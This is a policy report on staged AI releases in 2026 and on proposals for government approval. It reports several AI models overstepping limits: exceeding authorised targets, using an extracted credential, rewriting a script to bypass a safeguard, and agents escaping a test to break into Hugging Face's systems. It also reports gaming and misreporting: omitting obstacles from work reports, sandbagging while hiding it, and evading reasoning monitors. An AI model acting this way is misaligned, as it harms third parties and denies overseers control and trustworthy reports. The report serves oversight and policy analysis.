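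OpenAI also gave the finding little prominence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) has the same seven main points as the front of the card, which include Astra's improved respect for boundaries but not the simulated attacks. In the launch announcement, OpenAI highlighted its own test, in which Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases and Sol in 48%. Two days earlier, it had reported a rate of 56% for Sol in a test of this kind.

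The outside testers had little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days. It cautioned that the low rates of bad behaviour it saw were weak evidence, partly because Astra's reasoning showed awareness of the test in up to half of the samples. AISI could not finish testing whether Astra can evade monitoring while using tools. A developer can meet a launch-day deadline for documents by shortening the tests, without making the card look any less complete.

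### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra

Because of the Critical finding, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, strengthened its safeguards and made the launch version refuse advanced hacking work. According to Yeni Şafak, Altman told reporters that the model had gone through the White House's voluntary review and that officials had not asked for changes to its safety measures.

In September OpenAI stopped the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of a finding about whether the model stayed within its authorisation. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* connects the suspension to the concern that existing safeguards may not be enough for later models. OpenAI still sold GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, so it could act on a bad result without stopping the whole family. OpenAI remarked that GPT-6.1 Astra had not quite met the bar, but outsiders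 cannot tell from this where the bar was or how far GPT-6 Astra had cleared it.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. This time ChatGPT subscribers and API customers got the model at launch, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The newsletter thezvi, which quotes the system card at length, lists several unwelcome findings:

- GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first released model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI
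- it is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests
- it is more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work
- it had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests.

These findings changed the terms of the release but did not prevent it. OpenAI adjusted what the model refuses, and at launch it planned to offer the version with fewer hacking refusals only to a smaller, separately approved group called Daybreak Red.

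In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI had promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is well behaved, but it did not specify the limit. When GPT-6.2 Astra did worse on some of the monitoring tests, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had passed that limit. If OpenAI had set a number in September, before it knew how the next model would score, the promise would have been a real pre-decision condition.

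On 1 December, two weeks after the launch, AISI announced that both Astra models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had spent five months building it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, at a median cost of $429, and GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

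Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three limits of the result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result is still strong evidence of the models' ability, and it led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to urge organisations to redo their risk assessments.

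According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that customers got the model with stricter safeguards. OpenAI may therefore have known the result before launch, while the organisations that needed to prepare learned it two weeks after launch.

For GPT-6 Astra the gap was 89 days, but it did less harm than it could have. In September the outside evidence had been more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported a sharp improvement over Sol but no success on any of its hardest challenges, and the firm saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still rated the model Critical, based on its own tests. The December result therefore supported an assumption OpenAI had already made when it chose the safeguards, whereas late evidence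 is most dangerous when a developer has assumed that the risk is low.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-2

Anthropic gave much narrower access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, limiting it to selected partners. The public system card was still useful to people who could not use the model, because they could learn from it what attackers might soon be able to do.

Anthropic's case for acceptable risk depended heavily on who its users were, while OpenAI relied more on refusals, filters and monitoring, which it could keep in place as the number of users grew.

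Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview off general sale because of its hacking abilities gave defenders about five months. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* describes the Astra models as far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding ways into a network, though the comparison is loose because AISI had tested Mythos Preview on a smaller and weakly defended network. Still, by September paying customers could use a model with hacking abilities at least comparable to Mythos Preview's, though behind stronger safeguards.

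The best-known early example of a staged release is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it withheld the full model and published a much smaller version. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and other researchers had published a comparable model.

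OpenAI used the nine months to study misuse and work on ways to detect machine-written text. But each step released a different model, so a lack of misuse of the small version was only weak evidence about the full one. The full version wrote more convincingly, which made it more useful to a propagandist.

### What a limited stage can teach

A limited release is good for finding common problems. If a fault affects one session in 100, a developer that monitors 10,000 sessions should see it about 100 times. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, and use by even a few hundred customers would soon show how often that happens.

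Rare disasters are another matter. Suppose 10,000 independent sessions pass without a serious event. If the true chance of an event in each session is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^10,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 in 10,000.

That still allows 30,000 serious events in 100 million sessions. To lower the upper bound to one event in 100 million sessions, the developer would need about 300 million sessions without an event, far more than a limited release stage can provide.

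Before launch, OpenAI ran Astra in a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Socket reports that monitors raised 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. At that rate, 100 million similar tasks would produce about 63,000 flags. A flag does not necessarily mean a disaster, but in one case Astra had extracted a credential and used it to read Slack messages, and in another it had changed a script to get around a safeguard.

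The calculation also assumes that the sessions are independent. If the 10,000 sessions come from 50 companies that each run nearly the same task 200 times, the developer may in effect have only 50 separate observations. With no events in 50 observations, the upper bound is about 6 in 100, roughly 200 times higher than with 10,000 independent sessions.

It also assumes that the developer notices every event. If its monitors detect only half, the upper bound doubles to 6 in 10,000. When Astra was told to deliberately underperform on a software test and hide it, OpenAI's first-line monitor detected only 2.1% of cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not detect such behaviour reliably.

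Vetted users are also not a random sample of the public. A bank or a law firm is unlikely to attack a power grid, so a month without misuse by such customers is almost no evidence of how often unvetted users would try. A limited stage may, however, overstate how often the model itself misbehaves, because security firms give it long, difficult tasks with powerful tools, the conditions in which it is most likely to exceed its authorisation. A limited stage is therefore better evidence of how the model behaves than of how the public would use it.

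OpenAI could not have learned much from the limited release. On 3 September it announced that general access would follow within days, and it set no public conditions for that step. It had learned more from its own staff's use of Astra, which shaped the monitoring system it offered to customers.

### Whether each widening should be a separate decision

Wider access can change the risk as much as a new model does. For the Astra card, OpenAI tested the same model under its normal safeguards and under Daybreak Blue, the looser version for approved defenders. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a sample attack on a known flaw under normal safeguards, and 92% under Daybreak Blue. An approval based on the normal version's refusals therefore did not cover Daybreak Blue.

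OpenAI announced ChatGPT and API access in the same sentence, but API access had a weaker safeguard. OpenAI's monitor can pause a suspicious conversation in ChatGPT. Some API requests include nothing that links one to the next, so the monitor can't group them into a session or pause them automatically. API access therefore arguably needed its own justification.

OpenAI has previously treated expanding access to a model as a separate step. In June 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and continued testing while they used it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated 9 July, the month of the wider release, so the public received a card at both stages. However, the Midas Project alleges that the cards for all of these releases were incomplete because OpenAI left out the required risk tiers.

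The main objection is that separate decisions would burden small changes. A developer that adds ten customers to a preview should not have to write another 200 pages. Worse, requiring a full report at every step would encourage developers to save effort by releasing a model to everyone at once.

This is a good argument against requiring the same report every time, but a weaker one against having conditions at all, because the amount of new evidence required can depend on what changes. The EU's code already partly does this by requiring an updated report before a company makes a deliberate change that undermines its earlier reasoning.

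| Change | Danger that the last stage did not test | What the developer should have ready first |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more vetted companies of the same kind | Very little | A short note that the original reasons still apply |
| All paying customers | Deliberate misuse by strangers | Tests of the safeguards against determined attackers, and findings from the limited stage |
| A new way of connecting to the model | Monitoring that works less well there | Tests of the monitor on that connection |
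| Fewer refusals for approved users | Stolen accounts, and approved users who go too far | Tests of the looser version, and the rules for approving users |
| Downloadable weights | Anything the model can do without safeguards | The complete record |

A developer can prepare for several release steps at once, as OpenAI did when it put the Daybreak Blue results in the launch card weeks before it planned to widen Daybreak Blue access. If OpenAI had also specified which results from the first organisations would make it postpone general access, the extra document might have been a page long. Waiting to collect those results would probably have been a greater burden than writing the document.

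### Weights that anyone can download

At every stage of the Astra release, OpenAI could still have restricted or withdrawn the model. A developer that publishes downloadable weights cannot.

A model with published weights also loses most of its safeguards on the first day. Filters and monitors run on the developer's computers, so anyone who downloads the model can use it without them, and can also retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. AISI tested Astra with its filters off, a version ordinary customers cannot get. If OpenAI had published the weights, everyone would have had that version, and the results from Zero Energy would have described what any competent criminal could attempt for a few hundred dollars in computing costs.

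A limited release is hardly possible either, because a single recipient can share the file publicly. OpenAI could release GPT-2 in stages only because it had several models of different sizes.

The developer therefore needs the fullest record before it publishes the weights. The record should cover what the model can do with its safeguards removed and after hostile retraining, and include outside testers' finished results. If the model ran only on the developer's own computers, some of this evidence could reasonably come after release, but it must be ready before the weights are published.

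Supporters of open release can argue that outside researchers study a model better when they have the weights, and may find its faults sooner. This is often true, and is a good reason to give researchers the weights under secure conditions before publication. Supporters can also point to GPT-2, where withholding the full model achieved less once others had published a similar one. In such a case, a full assessment may well show that publication adds little danger, but the developer must complete it before publishing because it cannot act on the result afterwards.

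## Assessment before training and internal use, and proposals for government approval

A safety report due on release day comes too late if the model causes harm during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI has since proposed that developers justify a frontier training run before they continue it, and Anthropic has postponed several decisions about its unreleased models. Some members of Congress want the government to be able to stop dangerous models, and others want to require developers to get its permission first. None of their proposals had become law by early December 2026.

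### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face detected an intruder in its data-processing systems in mid-July. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own AI agents, which had escaped from a test environment, were responsible. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI found that the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers.

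No document due at release could have protected Hugging Face, because the attack came from a test, not a product launch. The EU's Model Report is due when a model enters the market, and California requires only periodic summaries of the risks from internal use.

The damage from such incidents has been small so far. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also reported since July that models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden. Some of these models got onto the internet and broke into websites, but without significant consequences, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. The incidents are good evidence that testing can harm outsiders, but weaker evidence of how serious that harm could be.

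Internal use can also speed up the development of more dangerous models, so a model can help shape its successor before the public has read anything about either. The nonprofit METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work.

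### Safety cases before training continues

Under OpenAI's September proposal, the documentation a developer writes before continuing a frontier training run would eventually be a safety case, with evidence for each step of its argument.

Suppose a developer wants to train a model for two more weeks and claims that the model will not reach any outside system in that time. The claim might depend on three others: that the test environment has no route to the internet, that a monitor would notice an escape attempt, and that staff could stop the run before the attempt succeeded. The developer could support these by having people try to break out of the environment, hiding fake escape attempts among the model's actions to test the monitor, and timing an emergency shutdown. If the monitor misses half of the fake attempts, a reader can see much more clearly than from a page of test scores which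 part of the argument has failed.

A safety case for training, unlike one for a finished product, has to include a forecast of the model's capabilities, because the model will be more capable at the end of the two weeks than when the developer tested it. The developer can allow a margin for unexpected progress or train for a shorter period before testing again.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against relying on safety cases to control the speed of AI development. Under the scheme he criticizes, a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and must halt development if it can't. He thinks this would act too late, because thieves could steal a company's methods long before it asked to deploy anything, and work might not slow as quickly as planned once a model was close to being dangerous. OpenAI's proposal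 is less open to this objection because it applies during training, but a safety case about one training run could still miss the theft of research ideas.

Westover also argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgement while companies pressed them to approve, and they might favour some companies for reasons unrelated to safety. Companies might then carry on much as before "but now with a stamp of approval". A scheme that punishes bad results would also discourage companies from running the tests in which models are most likely to misbehave.

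Westover would prefer fixed limits for now, such as barring models less than six months old from AI research, or capping the computing power companies use for it. An inspector can check a date or a quantity more easily than an argument. But a fixed limit treats harmless and dangerous models alike, and he wants a better science of risk assessment in the long run.

His objection about weak evidence is convincing for broad claims, such as that a model has no harmful aims, but less so for claims about containment, which people can test by attacking the test environment. Safety cases could therefore be useful during training even if nobody can yet write a good one for everything a model might do.

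### What Anthropic postponed

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for new laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) and described steps the company had already taken. The measures below come from reports of his statements in CyberScoop, Mynavi News (*Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026) and The Business Times (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

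| Decision | Delay | What ends the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Start pretraining, the first stage of training, for the next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
| Release new frontier models generally | No stated length | Anthropic's filters are good enough at detecting misuse |
| Use one frontier model fully inside the company | No stated length | Anthropic has tested it further and strengthened its monitoring |
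| Use a newly trained frontier model to make future models more capable | 14 days | The 14 days pass |

Amodei gave the six-week figure as a delay to pretraining, though CyberScoop described it as a delay to a public release. The pause on general releases is a separate measure. Small-scale research continues during the training delay, and safety and security researchers may use a new model during its first 14 days if Anthropic has found it safe for internal use.

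Amodei said the training delay was a precaution and that no incident had caused it. Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic now also assesses major advances in its algorithms before using them in training, checking their safety and how easily people can monitor the resulting model.

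Outsiders cannot easily verify any of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The company had told investors about the training delay in October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The blogger believes the delay was real because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic still released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the pause on releases was not complete.

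The 14-day wait may matter more than the six-week delay to pretraining, plausibly because it is repeated for every new model. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. He expects the 14-day wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if Anthropic keeps applying it as AI takes over more of the work. These estimates come from an uncertain forecasting model, which Lifland thinks slightly understates the effect of the pretraining delay.

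As announced, Anthropic's 14-day wait gives its researchers time to study the model but does not require them to finish an assessment before it ends. The Responsible Scaling Policy gives the company 30 days to publish its analysis of a significantly riskier model already in internal use. The model could therefore help build its successor for about two weeks before Anthropic publishes its reasons for considering that acceptable.

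### Periodic Risk Reports

The 30-day analysis is an exception to a regular schedule. Under version 3 of the policy, Anthropic publishes a single Risk Report covering its models every three to six months, whether or not it is about to release a model. It still writes system cards for individual releases.

A periodic report, unlike one tied to release, can cover models that the company has never released. It also suits risks shared by several models. If thieves could reach the computers that store the weights, or a monitor often missed bad behaviour, the problem would affect every model that depended on them, and it is better to explain it once than to repeat it in each model's system card. Staff are also under less pressure to reach a convenient conclusion when they write a report with no launch approaching.

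The main drawback is that the report may not be ready when a particular decision is made. Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on 31 March that describes its models as of 1 March, and publishes the next one on 30 September. A model that employees start using on 2 March might not be fully covered for almost seven months. The 30-day rule would shorten that time only if Anthropic itself decided that the model was significantly riskier.

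A schedule of three to six months is also slow compared with the pace of development. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models seven weeks later, so a developer can make several decisions between reports. A Risk Report therefore works better as a supplement to a document for each release than as a replacement for it. The equivalent for internal use would be a short assessment before employees get each new model, with the periodic report showing how the risks add up.

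thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* praises existing risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google as informative, because they revealed facts that embarrassed the companies. But thezvi doubts that a law could define a risk report tightly enough to stop a reluctant company from complying with empty text. Independent auditors could help, provided somebody can act on what they find.

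### Voluntary testing by the government

The US government already tests some models before release, but only if the developer agrees. Tam, of the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes the federal approach in late November as largely voluntary. It includes a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September. The White House review of GPT-6 Astra was voluntary too.

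Nobody has the burden of proof in a review that doesn't end in a government decision. Officials can warn a developer or ask it to wait, but the developer can release the model anyway. Government testers may still learn a great deal, and a company would find it awkward to ignore a serious warning.

Amodei has wanted mandatory tests since at least June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he asked for President Trump's executive order on AI to also require tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that in November he welcomed the Accord but argued that one company backing out of a voluntary promise is enough to endanger the public.

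### Permission to release, or a power to stop

A law can require a developer to get approval before releasing a model, or let the developer release it unless the government steps in. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear.

The same test results can block or allow a model's release, depending on who has to prove what. Suppose the best available tests suggest a 10% chance that a new model could enable a catastrophic attack. The developer could not release the model if it had to show that the chance was below 1%, but it could if the government had to show that the chance was above 50% to stop the release. Current tests leave a lot of room for doubt, so many models could fall between two such limits.

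Only one of the five main American proposals requires approval in this sense.

| Proposal | What someone must show, and to whom | Before which decision | Who has the burden of proof | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's five principles | The developer assesses the risks, and an agency or licensed tester tests the model | Training, internal use and release | Mostly the government, which must find an unacceptable risk | An outline for legislation, published on 30 November |
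| Anthropic's draft bill | To stop a model, the Department of Commerce must show a federal judge that it poses a severe near-term risk | No approval needed | The government | A private draft that Anthropic has shared with Congress |
| Senate draft | The government must judge a model unsafe | Release, which the government could block | The government at first; the company may then go to court | Under negotiation in September, with no published text |
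| FRONTIER Act | To issue an emergency order, the Secretary of Commerce must find an imminent catastrophic risk | No approval needed, but an order can halt development, internal use or deployment | The government | In two House committees |
| Sanders–Casar bill | The developer must satisfy a new federal department | Development, distribution and deployment | The developer | In committee |

The last proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. Developers would need authorisation to develop certain advanced models and approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. This resembles the separate decisions on building and operating a nuclear plant, but the bill would also permanently ban superintelligence. Some people who recklessly broke the law could go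 to prison for up to 20 years.

The ban's scope depends on how superintelligence is defined. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several of the criteria, including the ability to accelerate AI research, get into secured systems without authorisation, and keep running when a human tries to shut the model down. The ban would be much narrower if a model had to meet all the criteria, but if one were enough, it might cover models that companies already use, since AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

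The FRONTIER Act has support from both parties and had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) dates its introduction to 23 July. That date comes from the congressional record and is more reliable than the June date given by Crowell & Moring. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The very largest would also have to hire licensed outside organisations to assess their governance and safeguards continuously. The Secretary of Commerce could use these organisations' findings and the incident reports to suspend a model, even one that only employees were using. However, the danger would have to be "imminent", so one that might take a year to develop would probably not qualify.

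Anthropic's draft bill would make it even harder to stop a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. The danger would have to be foreseeable and near-term, threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent danger of this kind to the department within 72 hours.

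Less is known about the Senate draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Under the draft, developers would have a legal duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. If a company challenged an order, the result might depend on whether the judge deferred to the government's experts or reviewed the evidence independently.

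Under Amodei's principles, developers would have to complete a risk assessment each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block training, internal use or release if it found an unacceptable risk. It could also block a model that had reached a certain level of ability without matching improvements in safety. This rule is closer to government approval, because the developer might have to show that its safeguards were good enough. Amodei has not specified who would have to prove whether they were, though he suggested that a federal AI centre could decide when a pause was warranted.

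He also proposes that a much more capable model should not be used to improve future models for its first 60 to 90 days. Nobody would have to prove anything during that period unless the responsible agency wanted to extend it. Customers could still use the model, so the rule would delay the next generation more than the current one.

A power to stop models might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Officials can act only on a danger they know about, and OpenAI did not publicly accept responsibility until about a week after Hugging Face detected the intruder. Requiring approval before the test would have made someone outside OpenAI examine the test environment first. That might have helped, but the examiner could have misjudged the environment's security as OpenAI did.

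None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but a Republican president can veto such legislation. The change of majority also makes the Senate draft less certain, since two of its three negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz, now lead the Senate and its Commerce Committee.

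### Objections that the rules would be too strict

Delay does harm if AI helps to cure diseases or makes useful work cheaper. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. An approval office with too few experts could hold up a harmless model for months, and the people who would have benefited might never know what they had missed. This is a better argument for deadlines and a well-staffed office than for having no review, but it is a reason to require approval only for the most capable models.

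Others fear that regulation would protect the largest companies from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that firms with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The rules would not directly cover most small firms. The framework behind Anthropic's draft bill covers a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. Le Pogam's argument is stronger for a company trying to become one of these large developers, because it may have nothing to sell while it waits for approval of a new model, whereas an established developer can sell its older ones.

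Le Pogam also complains that Amodei wrote at length about making AI trustworthy but said nothing about the officials who could switch it off. A right to challenge these officials' decisions in court, as in the Senate draft, would partly address this concern. Lifland thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he would still rather give the power to the government than leave it with the companies.

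President Trump's main objection is that strict rules would slow American progress and let China catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a reason to doubt this. It estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. Holding American models back for testing would give Chinese developers less to copy, so the gap might stay about the same. This would work only if American companies kept their unreleased work secret, so security before release becomes even more important.

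### Objections that the rules would permit too much

Casar and Sanders object that Amodei wants to slow down an industry that should stop. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland disagrees and would pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States sought an agreement with China. He doubts that a waiting period alone would provide enough time, and estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

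Common Dreams quotes a similar criticism from Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who says the proposed waits would still let companies get "dangerously close to the line". He is right that a fixed wait does not guarantee safety. A developer could study a model for 90 days, fail to understand it, and use it to build the next one on day 91. The agency's power to extend the wait would help only if the developer had to report its findings before the wait ended.

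Other critics accept many of Amodei's principles but doubt Anthropic's commitment to them. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI notes that the only federal bill the company has promoted is its own draft, which falls well short of what Amodei proposes in his essay. Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal training and states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. The draft would let the government act only against the most serious near-term dangers, and it would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

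The draft came out only weeks before the essay, so Anthropic may have changed its mind, and Amodei has promised to make legislation based on his principles one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that the company will keep opposing strong laws. To find out, he suggests that someone write the bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.
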